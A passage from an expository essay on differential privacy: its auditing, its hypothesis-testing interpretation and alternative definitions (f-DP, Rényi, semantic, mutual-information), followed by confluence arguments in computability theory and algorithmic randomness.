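A company's claimed ε may be wrong because its programmers made a mistake or because the proof doesn't apply to the software it runs. An outsider can check by attacking the mechanism and measuring the success rate. If an attack detects a record 20% of the time with 1% false alarms, and δ is 0, the second inequality gives 0.20 ≤ e^ε × 0.01. So ε is at least ln 20, about 3, and a claim of ε = 1 must be false.

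With δ included, the two inequalities become

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate), and

ε ≥ ln((1 − false-alarm rate − δ) / miss rate).

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating private synthetic data, uses whichever bound is larger. The name comes from "canaries", invented records that auditors plant in the data because they are easy to recognize later. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general procedure:

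1. Take a dataset and make a second one by adding a canary.
2. Toss a coin to choose one of the two, and run the mechanism on it.
3. Give the output to an attack, which produces a score for how likely it is that the canary was present.
4. Repeat many times, then choose a cut-off for the score and count the errors.
5. Calculate a lower bound on ε from the two error rates, allowing for chance.

The allowance for chance can be large. Suppose an attack detects the canary in 200 of 1,000 runs that include it and raises 10 false alarms in 1,000 runs that don't. The observed rates are 20% and 1%, but with 95% confidence in both together, we can conclude only that the detection rate is above about 17.6% and the false-alarm rate is below about 1.8%. This reduces the lower bound on ε from 3.0 to about 2.3. Even if an attack made no mistakes in all 2,000 runs, we could conclude only that ε is at least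 5.6, because an attack with a false-alarm rate of a third of a percent could still raise no false alarms in 1,000 runs.

Training a large model thousands of times is too expensive, so auditors often plant many canaries and train only once. Each canary then serves as a small separate test, and together they can provide enough evidence, as *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) explains. But the resulting lower bounds on ε are often weak. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers in this way. For models trained with ε = 1, every kind of canary gave a lower bound close to zero. At ε = 10, two versions of the paper's own method gave average bounds of only 0.72 and 0.98. A low bound may mean that the model is more private than its designers promised, or just that the attack was poor. The theorem covers every possible test, and an auditor tries only a few, so an audit can refute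 a claimed ε but can't confirm one.

*SnapAudit* (2025) refuted a claimed privacy guarantee. It audits systems in which a language model receives private examples in its prompt and noise hides each example's influence on the answer. In a system with a theoretical ε of 16, the audit measured 17.34 from the outputs alone. The cause was a standard formula for choosing the amount of Gaussian noise. The formula's usual proof covers only ε below 1, but people commonly use it for much larger values, where it can prescribe too little noise.

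*SnapAudit* also discusses programmers who confuse the variance of the noise with its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the standard deviation should be 4 and the program uses 16, the output is needlessly inaccurate but still private. If it should be 0.5 and the program uses 0.25, there is too little noise to provide the promised privacy. A privacy test of only the first case would not reveal the error.

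### What counts as one record

Both of the equivalent definitions refer to neighbouring datasets, and someone has to decide which datasets count as neighbouring. Near and Darais call this choice the unit of privacy and warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not comparable if their units differ.

A café might publish sales statistics with ε = 0.5, treating each purchase as a record. A customer who made one purchase gets the full protection. For a customer who made 20, removing all 20 records can change the probability of an output by a factor of e^0.5 for each record, or e¹⁰ (about 22,000) in total, so the effective ε is 10. The café could instead treat all of a customer's purchases as one record, but it would then need more noise to keep ε at 0.5. The theorem is true under either choice, so it can't show which one is right.

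### Who chooses ε

Cryptographers mostly avoid choosing a number by requiring the adversary's advantage to be negligible, but this wouldn't work for statistics. If a dataset covers a million people and ε is one in a billion, replacing every record, one at a time, changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε per record, and so by at most e^0.001, or about 0.1%, in total. The agency would publish practically the same thing whatever the data were. For the output to be useful, ε must be large enough for the records to make some difference collectively, and then each record may make a small difference too.

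The theorem does help people understand what they are choosing. With δ = 0 and 1% false alarms, these are the highest detection rates that each ε permits:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.996% |

A particular mechanism may give more protection than these limits require, and real observers rarely know all the other records. But at ε = 5 or more, the guarantee alone rules out very little.

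In their draft, Near and Darais describe ε of at most 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and Near and Darais cite experiments in which values near the top of this range did not always give meaningful protection. They add that the effect depends heavily on the situation, and they list the choice of ε as an open question. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version, NIST Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025, and it is the agency's current guidance. On its release, Gary Howarth, a co-author, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that people had to answer the question anew each time.

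*Investigating Statistical Privacy Frameworks from the Perspective of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) uses limits on an observer's hypothesis tests to reason about the choice of ε, and notes that few earlier papers had addressed that choice. Tests are probably a better basis for it than a bare ratio of probabilities, because people can say how often they would accept being found out, though they must still decide what rate is acceptable.

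### The goal that Dwork and Naor ruled out

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. This goal is much like semantic security, with the published statistics in place of the ciphertext. Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful database can achieve a natural version of Dalenius's goal.

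The difficulty comes from what people already know. In Dwork's example, someone knows only that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can infer little about her height without knowing the average. Once an agency publishes it, they can calculate her height exactly, even if she isn't Lithuanian and the agency has no data about her.

The general proof works the same way, with a one-time pad. If a database is useful, its users learn something from it that they couldn't have predicted. Suppose the adversary has been given a secret about some person, encrypted with a key that anyone can compute from the published statistics. The adversary can then read the secret only with the help of the statistics. If the statistics contain noise, the proof needs a more careful way to compute the key, so that the noise doesn't change it. Adding more noise prevents the disclosure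 only if it also makes the database useless.

Encryption doesn't have this problem because an adversary isn't supposed to learn anything from a ciphertext, whereas a statistical table is meant to inform every reader, including the adversary.

Differential privacy therefore has a different goal. Near and Darais say that a database should not enable anyone to learn something about a person that they could not learn without that person's data. This allows inferences that do not depend on the person's data. For example, if the statistics show that most people called Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, readers may conclude that a particular Joe probably does, even if nobody has ever collected data about him.

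So the word "private" had at least two informal meanings, and the one closest to semantic security turned out to be unattainable. The theorem about tests concerns only the other one. Someone who thinks privacy means safety from inferences will not change their mind on learning that differential privacy has an equivalent definition, because that definition permits the same inferences.

### Ten people in one household

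Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that even the more modest goal depends on how the data arose. They imagine that Bob lives with nine relatives and that a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. An observer asks how many people at Bob's address are ill. The true answer is 0 or 10, and a given published answer can be up to e^(10ε) times as probable in one case as in the other.

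Suppose the mechanism adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, and the observer concludes that Bob is ill if the published number is above 5. The false-alarm rate is about 4%. The observer detects Bob's illness about 96% of the time because his relatives' records change along with his. If only Bob's own record were in doubt, an observer with the same false-alarm rate could detect his illness at most 7% of the time.

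This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the theorem compares two fixed datasets that differ in one record, while the household's two possible datasets differ in ten. But it does matter for Wasserman and Zhou's version, in which the observer tests one value of Bob's record against another while the remaining records are random. They assume that all the records are independent, so the other records have the same distribution whether Bob is ill or not, and averaging over them preserves the limit of e^ε. The records in Bob's family are not independent, so the limit doesn't hold there.

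Kifer and Machanavajjhala drew a general lesson: no definition can guarantee both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data arose.

Michael Tschantz, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta replied in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2020) that the dispute confuses what an observer can infer about Bob from the output with the effect of Bob's record on the output. If we change his record and leave his relatives' records alone, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however contagious the disease is. Differential privacy limits this effect without any assumption about independence. An assumption is necessary only to derive an equally strong limit on inferences. They see this as an example of the difference between correlation and causation, since a weak causal effect can accompany a strong correlation.

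Auditors already measure the causal quantity. They toss a coin to decide whether to include a canary, just as a clinical trial assigns treatment at random, so the canary's presence is unrelated to the rest of the data.

The causal reading seems to be the right account of what differential privacy guarantees, and it explains why someone might reasonably agree to take part in a survey. If Bob withdraws his record, the other nine records in his household still reveal his illness, so taking part adds little to his risk. But this may not comfort him, since he wanted to keep his illness secret. An agency that shares his concern can count a household as one record. To keep the same ε, it then needs ten times as much noise for a household of ten, and it can no longer say much about any single address. The equivalence with hypothesis tests holds for both households and individuals, so the agency has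 to decide on other grounds which to protect.

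## Other definitions of differential privacy and which of them are equivalent

Researchers have proposed many variants of differential privacy, partly because ε and δ describe most mechanisms poorly. Suppose the hospital adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its diabetes count, which is 632 with Alice's record and 631 without it. An observer who tolerates 5% false alarms does best to conclude that Alice is in the data when the published number exceeds 632.645. If she is absent, the number exceeds this threshold only when the noise is above 1.645, which has probability 5%. If she is present, noise above 0.645 is enough, so the observer detects her record 26% of the time.

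This mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Here are four of them, with the highest detection rate that each pair alone would allow at 5% false alarms:

| ε | δ | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 98% |

All four pairs are correct. But agencies usually want a very small δ, and someone who knew only the last pair would have to allow for a detection rate of 98% when the true rate is 26%.

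### A curve instead of two numbers

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, replaced the two numbers with a curve. The trade-off function of two distributions P and Q gives the lowest miss rate that any test between them can reach at each false-alarm rate a:

T(P, Q)(a) = the smallest miss rate among tests whose false-alarm rate is at most a.

The curve never rises, never bends downwards and never lies above 1 − a, the miss rate of an observer who ignores the output. Any continuous curve with these properties is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions. A mechanism M satisfies f-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D₀ and D₁ and every a,

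T(M(D₀), M(D₁))(a) ≥ f(a).

Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case in which f consists of straight lines, namely the largest of 0, 1 − δ − e^ε × a and e^−ε × (1 − δ − a). For normal noise, the curve is

G(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and μ is the effect of one record on the true answer, measured in standard deviations of the noise. In the hospital's case μ is 1. With a = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and Φ(0.645) is a miss rate of 74%. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an observer can keep both error rates down to 7%.

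The curve also makes it easier to keep track of repeated analyses. If the hospital publishes its count four times, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation 2, an observer can average the four numbers and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 1. Four releases with μ = 0.5 therefore give the same privacy as one release with μ = 1. In general, a trade-off function can describe the combined privacy of several analyses exactly, which no single pair (ε, δ) can do.

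Dong and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions a long series of analyses, each revealing very little, approaches one of these normal curves, so they called the normal case "canonical". In *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I resolution of the s^2=2k conjecture*, Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni (2025) worked out all the curves that such a series can approach. The normal case now looks less special because its curves are one family among many. Others come from the Poisson distribution, which usually describes counts of rare events.

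### Exact restatements

Several definitions are exactly equivalent to f-differential privacy. If the curve is symmetric, a mechanism satisfies f-differential privacy exactly when it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε with the corresponding δ. Each pair gives two straight lines that touch the curve from below, and together all the lines determine the curve. The table above lists four of these pairs for μ = 1.

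Pandey and colleagues give a Bayesian version. Suppose an observer initially believes that Alice is in the data with probability λ, then uses the mechanism's output to guess whether she is. For the hospital's mechanism and λ = 1/2, the observer's lowest possible error rate is 31%. The lowest error rates for all values of λ determine the trade-off function, and vice versa.

Another exact equivalence holds in the local model, where people randomize their own records before sending them in, as in randomized response. For two distributions P and Q, let E(P, Q) be the largest value of P(S) − e^ε × Q(S) over all sets S. Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon (2021), in *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence*, proved that a randomizer satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if, for every pair of distributions of records, it reduces E to at most δ times its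 original value. If everyone in one population has record x and everyone in the other has a different record x′, E starts at 1 and the condition is the usual definition.

None of these results is a convergence. They restate one idea, and their authors were looking for restatements.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1950 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about two pairs of distributions, (P, Q) and (P′, Q′). The trade-off function of P and Q lies on or below that of P′ and Q′ everywhere if and only if some randomized algorithm turns P into P′ and Q into Q′.

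One direction is easy, since any test on processed output is also a test on the original output. The other direction is surprising. By Blackwell's theorem, if (P, Q) is at least as easy to tell apart as another pair at every false-alarm rate, some algorithm can turn output from P or Q into output with exactly the corresponding distribution in the other pair, without knowing which of the two it was given. For example, randomized response gives "yes" with probability 3/4 or 1/4, depending on the truth. Reversing the answer a quarter of the time turns these probabilities into 5/8 and 3/8.

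Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, uses the theorem to argue that hypothesis testing is "the right language" for differential privacy. His first axiom is that a definition should work "via hypothesis testing", through some measure D of how far apart the output distributions are on neighbouring datasets. His second is that the definition should respect post-processing, meaning that further computation on the output never increases D. He derives from these axioms a representation theorem showing that D can depend on the two distributions only through their trade-off function.

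Suppose (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) have the same trade-off function. By Blackwell's theorem, some algorithm turns the first pair into the second, so D(P, Q) is at least D(P′, Q′). Another algorithm turns the second pair into the first, so the reverse inequality also holds, and the two values are equal.

### How much the two axioms assume

The post-processing requirement is hard to reject, and it rules out measuring privacy loss by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Publishing a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies this distance by 1,000 but reveals nothing more.

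Su's argument relies only on Blackwell's theorem and post-processing, so it doesn't need the full axiom about hypothesis testing, which looks circular because it includes what he wants to show. It needs only the weaker assumption that a definition compares two output distributions at a time. The theorem is a real result under this assumption, because the definition must still be a function of the trade-off curve even though the assumption doesn't mention hypothesis testing.

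Even the weaker assumption excludes rules about the published figures themselves, such as an old rule of thumb against answering any question about the average of fewer than k people. It also excludes definitions that consider only efficient observers, as cryptographers do, because Blackwell's algorithm might take too long for such an observer to run. Finally, it excludes definitions that start from an observer's beliefs about the whole dataset, because these involve more than two distributions.

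The axioms also allow unsuitable choices of D. If D is always 0, both axioms hold and every mechanism counts as perfectly private. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, also satisfies them. Su mentions it as a warning that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, although the printed text calls it "not inappropriate", evidently by mistake. So the theorem does not show that definitions of differential privacy agree with each other, because although they all depend on the same curve, they can keep different parts of it.

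### Why Rényi divergences give a different order

The Rényi divergence of order γ, for γ above 1, is

D(P, Q) = ln(average of (P/Q)^γ over outputs drawn from Q) / (γ − 1).

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, limits the Rényi divergence between a mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets. It is popular in machine learning because it makes the total privacy loss over a long series of analyses easy to bound. Rényi divergences, even those of all orders taken together, don't order mechanisms in the same way as trade-off functions.

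Su and Dong and colleagues compare a pair of biased coins with a pair of normal distributions. In one version, the coins represent randomized response with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the means of the normal distributions are ln 3 (about 1.1) standard deviations apart. The divergence is smaller for the coins at every order (at order 2, it is 0.85 compared with 1.21). The coins therefore appear more private, but an observer's detection rates are as follows.

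| False alarms | Detection with coins | Detection with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 29% |
| 25% | 75% | 66% |

The curves cross, so by Blackwell's theorem no algorithm can turn either pair into the other. In the terminology of *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), the pairs are not Blackwell ordered. The divergences don't show this because they average powers of the ratio P/Q, and high powers give great weight to rare outputs, which matter little to an observer who tolerates 25% false alarms. The ratio has no upper limit for normal noise but never exceeds 3 for the coins.

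Balle and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a test reduces an output to a yes or a no. They show that a measure of distance has a direct interpretation in terms of tests only if yes-or-no summaries are enough to recover its full value. The measure behind (ε, δ)-differential privacy meets this condition, but Rényi divergences do not, because no fixed number of categories is always enough to recover their full value.

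A Rényi guarantee still implies some trade-off curve, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) notes. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows which curve is the best possible. Each Rényi order rules out some combinations of false-alarm rate and miss rate, and the best curve is the boundary of the combinations that no order rules out.

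For the hospital's mechanism, with μ = 1 and 5% false alarms, this rule gives a maximum detection rate of about 34%, while the true maximum is 26%. No rule that uses only the divergences can give a lower maximum, because a mechanism that outputs 1 with probability 5% on one dataset and 34% on its neighbour, and 0 otherwise, stays within the same Rényi limits at every order, and an observer detects the record 34% of the time. Riess and colleagues use two-outcome mechanisms like this one to prove that their rule is optimal. For randomized response, the conversion is exact.

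### What the observer would have believed without Alice's record

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, start from an observer's beliefs about the data. As in Shannon's account of secrecy, these beliefs are a probability distribution over all possible datasets, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule after seeing the output. A definition can't require that the beliefs hardly change, because Dwork and Naor showed that no useful database could satisfy it.

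Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what an observer believes after seeing the mechanism's output with what the observer would have believed after seeing the same output if the mechanism had replaced one person's record with a fixed default. A mechanism has semantic privacy at level s if, for every initial belief, every output and every person, the two resulting beliefs differ by at most s in the probability of any claim about the data.

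This definition and ε-differential privacy imply each other, but only with changed parameters. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's proof shows that ε-differential privacy implies semantic privacy at level e^(2ε) − 1. (Their main statement of the theorem has e^ε − 1.) In the other direction, level s implies differential privacy with ε = 6s, provided s is at most 0.225. Zhao (2019), in *Relations Among Different Privacy Notions*, improved the second step to

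e^ε = (1/2 + s) / (1/2 − s).

If we start with ε = 0.1, the first step gives s = 0.22. Going back, we get ε = 1.33 by the original theorem and 0.95 by Zhao's.

Most of this loss comes from the proofs. Replacing Alice's record changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε on any dataset, so it changes the odds of any claim by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Multiplying odds by K can move a probability by at most (√K − 1)/(√K + 1). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.05 instead of 0.22, and Zhao's formula then converts it back to ε = 0.2.

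But no proof can make the correspondence exact. For example, one mechanism publishes Alice's yes-or-no answer and another publishes whether Alice's and Bob's answers differ, and each is correct with probability 3/4. Both have ε = ln 3 and the same worst-case trade-off function. For the first mechanism, an output can change an observer's belief by at most 27 percentage points.

For the second, suppose the observer knows that Alice said "yes", knows nothing about Bob's answer, and the mechanism reports that the two answers differ. The observer is now 75% sure that Bob said "no". If the mechanism had replaced Alice's answer with a default of "no", the same output would have made the observer 75% sure that Bob said "yes". The two beliefs differ by 50 points. Semantic privacy thus depends on more than the trade-off function, and Su's axioms do not cover it.

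With a positive δ the losses are larger. The semantic version then requires the limit on beliefs to hold for all n people at once, except with probability δ′. If δ is below (1 − e^−ε)²/n, then (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies this version with

s = e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) and δ′ = 4√(nδ).

For 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, a δ of one in ten million gives a δ′ of almost 13%, and a δ of one in a trillion gives 0.04%. The converse weakens the parameters much less, increasing ε by a constant factor and doubling δ.

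The proofs take more work than the one for hypothesis tests, and the definition describes a guarantee that a survey participant might ask for. But its origin is not entirely independent. Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit the idea to Dwork and McSherry, two of the four people who proposed differential privacy, so the definition spells out what the inventors already had in mind.

### Mutual information

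Cuff and Yu (2016) approach differential privacy through information theory in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*. The mutual information of two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under randomized response, an answer to a yes-or-no question contains up to 0.13 nats of information about the truth (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whereas a direct answer contains up to 0.69.

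Write Xᵢ for person i's record, X₋ᵢ for all the other records and Y for the output. Cuff and Yu require that

I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε

for every person i and every joint distribution of the whole dataset. The vertical bar means that the observer already knows all the other records. Both the conditioning and the maximum over distributions are necessary, as two examples show.

If we drop the conditioning and assume that the records are independent, fair coin flips, a mechanism that publishes whether the number of 1s is odd reveals nothing about any single record. But anyone who knows all the other records can work out Alice's exactly.

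A definition that keeps the conditioning but considers only fair coin flips is too weak. It allows a mechanism that publishes Alice's record whenever everyone else's is 0 and publishes nothing otherwise. With 100 other people, the mechanism almost never publishes her record under the assumed distribution, so the average information revealed about it is close to zero. But if everyone else's record really is 0, Alice has no protection. The cipher that left the all-zero message unencrypted had the same flaw, and the remedy is again to cover every distribution.

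Cuff and Yu prove that ε-differential privacy implies their condition, with ε² in place of ε when ε is below 1. Their condition implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with parameters that go to zero as the information does. (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies their condition only if either the records or the outputs have a limited number of possible values, and the parameters depend on that number. For example, the earlier mechanism that publishes one random person's record, with the name, satisfies (0, 1/n)-differential privacy. If a record has K possible values, this mechanism reveals up to (ln K)/n nats about each person, which grows without limit as K does.

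Cuff and Yu started from information theory, unlike Dwork and her colleagues. Their definition is natural in hindsight, but they designed it to be equivalent to differential privacy. Earlier papers had used mutual information without the conditioning or with a fixed distribution, and had found only one-way bounds. Cuff and Yu describe the conditioning as crucial for an equivalence.

### One condition, two verdicts

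Barber and Duchi rejected the total variation definition because a limit of 1/n also allows the mechanism that publishes a random person's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith reject it too. Every output of this mechanism makes the observer certain of somebody's record, so the mechanism does not satisfy semantic privacy at any level below 1. A limit far below 1/n would make the statistics useless, as would a negligible ε.

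They also criticize the testing view. Under differential privacy, a test indicates that Alice is in the data with about the same probability whether or not she is. That description also fits the total variation definition, so it is hard to judge from a statement about tests alone whether a definition protects anyone.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith also list a variant based on mutual information, which requires the output to contain little information about each record whenever the records are independent of one another. The random-record mechanism passes it, and they present it as a failure. But the variant is equivalent to Cuff and Yu's definition, which Cuff and Yu prove equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Cuff and Yu's definition implies the variant because, when the records are independent, knowing the others can only increase what the output reveals about Alice's. The variant implies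 Cuff and Yu's definition because it includes the case in which the other records are certain, which covers an observer who knows them.

Both papers are right, because they use different standards of equivalence. Cuff and Yu call two definitions equivalent if we can make the parameters of either one as small as we like by making those of the other small enough. They point out that by this standard even the total variation definition is equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. A mechanism with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ has a total variation distance of at most 0.05. But a limit of 0.05 also allows a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset one time in twenty and otherwise publishes nothing.

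Mutual information does somewhat better than total variation. With 10,000 yes-or-no records, the random-record mechanism reveals up to 0.00007 nats about each person. A count with normal noise of standard deviation 50 reveals at most 0.00005, so a limit between these values allows a useful count and excludes the random-record mechanism. The same limit would still allow a mechanism that publishes a random record in one release out of a hundred. To exclude that, the agency would need a limit a hundred times lower, which would require about ten times as much noise in the count. If it instead uses separate parameters for ordinary leaks (ε) and catastrophic ones (δ), it can make δ tiny with little extra noise.

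## When agreement between definitions is evidence that they are correct

Logicians argued from equivalent definitions half a century before cryptographers did. In the 1930s they wanted to know whether there is a method for deciding if any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. A method meant a calculation that a person can carry out by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. Someone who found such a method could just describe it, but to prove that none exists, logicians needed an exact definition of a method.

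### Church's argument and Gödel's doubts

Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene had a candidate definition of calculability, λ-definability, in which calculation consists of repeated substitution. According to Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, Church had almost convinced himself that it couldn't even express subtracting 1 from a number, until Kleene found a way in 1932. After that, every calculable function Kleene tried turned out to be λ-definable, and Church began to think that all calculable functions were. Kleene writes in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that this outcome came about "quite unexpectedly".

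Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability covered it. In 1934 Gödel presented the general recursive functions, whose values follow from a finite list of equations. For example, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 determine every sum. Church and Kleene then proved that these are exactly the λ-definable functions.

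Church argued in 1936 that the agreement between two such different and "equally natural" definitions was a reason to believe they were correct. Kleene added several more equivalent definitions in a 1952 textbook, and Robin Gandy later named this the argument by confluence. Philosophers use "confluence" to mean the equivalence of definitions that began from different motivations. Gödel wasn't persuaded, even though one of the two original definitions was his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after he saw Turing's formulation.

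### Equivalent definitions that were all too narrow

Gödel had a point, because equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong. Georg Kreisel asked what rules out "a systematic error" shared by all of them.

An earlier example is the class of primitive recursive functions, which has several equivalent definitions but does not contain every calculable function, as Wilhelm Ackermann had shown in 1928. These functions are, roughly, those built up from simple ones by rules that calculate each value from the one before. In 1935 Rózsa Péter showed that the class stays the same under two rules that seem more generous, one that lets a value depend on all earlier values and one that lets the function appear inside itself. Dropping some of what the ordinary rule allows does not change the class either.

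A short argument, called diagonalization, also shows this. List all the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

Then g differs from every function on the list, since it differs from fₙ at n. But anyone can calculate g by looking up the nth function and working out its value at n, so g is calculable but not primitive recursive.

When Kleene first heard Church's thesis, he thought it must be wrong and tried to refute it by diagonalization. He failed, and then accepted the thesis. A list of all λ-definitions includes some whose calculations never finish, and no method can pick these out in advance, so someone who tries to calculate g(n) may wait forever for the value of fₙ(n). The same argument shows that primitive recursion is too narrow. Its failure against λ-definability seems to be better evidence that the definition is correct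 than the existence of equivalent definitions.

### Turing's clerk

In 1936, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated with pencil and paper, and Turing began by listing what such a clerk can do. The clerk writes symbols in squares, using only finitely many kinds of symbol. The clerk can see only a limited number of squares at once and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. The clerk's next action depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Every operation breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol.

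Turing then showed that a simple machine, with a paper tape and a finite number of internal states, can do whatever a clerk with these limits can do. Anyone who accepts that clerks have these limits must therefore accept that the machine can carry out any calculation a clerk can. Turing also proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions.

Church conceded that Turing's definition, unlike his own, made the match with the ordinary notion "evident immediately". The philosopher Juliette Kennedy uses the term "grounding" for this, where one of several equivalent definitions stands out as "indubitably adequate" because it comes from a direct analysis of the informal notion. She thinks the earlier agreement between definitions was only weak evidence until Turing grounded it. It then became important, since the other definitions had evidently been attempts at the notion Turing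 had analysed.

Turing's list can still be disputed. Gandy thought Turing moved too quickly from sheets of paper to a one-dimensional tape, and Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing, so its states might not stay finite in number. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but thinks that analyses based on Turing's work are circular. Turing machines handle symbols, so we need a notation before we can say which function of numbers a machine computes. Suppose someone writes each number n in the usual way, but adds a star if the nth computer program eventually stops. A machine could then "compute" whether any program stops by looking for the star, although no machine can do this with the usual notation. To exclude the starred notation, we have to require that people can compute the notation itself, which relies on the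 concept we were trying to define.

This is a fair objection to calling the analysis complete, but it weakens the thesis less, because nobody could actually write down numbers in the starred notation. A grounded definition can still be doubted, but its grounding gives critics particular claims about clerks and paper to dispute.

### Thirteen measurements of the same number

*Confluence and Classification* (Chen, 2024) distinguishes between using equivalent definitions to argue that a definition is correct, that a subject is worth pursuing, and that a concept survives attempts to stretch it. Only the first argument depends on an informal notion that the definitions are supposed to match, and Chen thinks it also needs something like Turing's analysis.

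He compares it to the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of molecules in the early twentieth century. Perrin collected 13 ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They used phenomena as different as radioactivity and the viscosity of gases, and they gave about the same answer. Penelope Maddy points out that different methods of calculating atomic weights had already converged by 1860 without settling whether atoms exist, so Perrin's argument may depend on more than agreement, despite appearances.

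Robert Hudson, whom Chen quotes, thinks one of Perrin's experiments was decisive, not the number of methods. He doubts that we can "tip the scale" with 13 independent derivations instead of 10. In the experiment, Perrin watched tiny grains suspended in a liquid and found that they thin out with height, as the air does in the atmosphere. The grains gave him a visible model of how molecules behave. Chen regards this experiment as the counterpart of Turing's analysis, because it showed what all the methods were measuring.

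### Three definitions of a random sequence

Algorithmic randomness is a harder case, because its definitions agree very well but apparently no one has done for it what Turing did for computability. The problem is to define which infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are random. Probability alone can't settle this, since a fair coin produces any particular sequence with probability 0, whether it is 101010… or has no pattern. In *Algorithmic Randomness 2*, Downey lists three informal ideas: a random sequence has no distinguishing features, is hard to describe, and can't be predicted.

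Per Martin-Löf made the first idea exact in the 1960s using statistical tests. A Martin-Löf test is an algorithm that lists finite strings at each level k, such that an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ of beginning with one of them. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, it begins with one of the listed strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes this as rejecting the sequence at every level of significance. For example, a test can reject sequences whose every second digit is 0 by listing, at level k, all strings of 2k digits with 0s in the even places. These strings have a total probability of 2⁻ᵏ, and the sequence 101010… fails the test. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

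The second definition uses incompressibility. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A sequence is incompressible if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(first n digits) ≥ n − c.

A million digits of 101010… fall far short of this, because a very short program can print them.

The third definition uses a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each digit at fair odds. A sequence is unpredictable if no allowed strategy wins an unlimited amount on it. A strategy is allowed if an algorithm can approximate the gambler's capital from below as closely as we like, even if it can't compute how close each approximation is.

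All three definitions pick out the same sequences. *Notes on random reals* (2012) has a short proof that passing every test implies incompressibility. Suppose a program prints x and is at least k digits shorter than x. The probability that coin tosses spell out x is at most 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that they spell out the program. Since no program is the beginning of another, the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. The strings that can be shortened by at least k digits therefore have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. An algorithm can list them by running all programs, so they form a Martin-Löf test, and any sequence that passes this test is incompressible. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) explains that logicians prove the converse by using a test that a sequence fails to build a machine that compresses the sequence.

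If a sequence fails a test, a gambler can also use the test to win by betting on the sequence. The gambler sets aside half a coin for level 1, a quarter for level 2 and so on, and bets each sum on the strings listed at its level. At fair odds, a stake of 2⁻ᵏ on an event with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ pays at least one coin if the event occurs. If the sequence fails at every level, every bet pays at least one coin, so the winnings have no limit.

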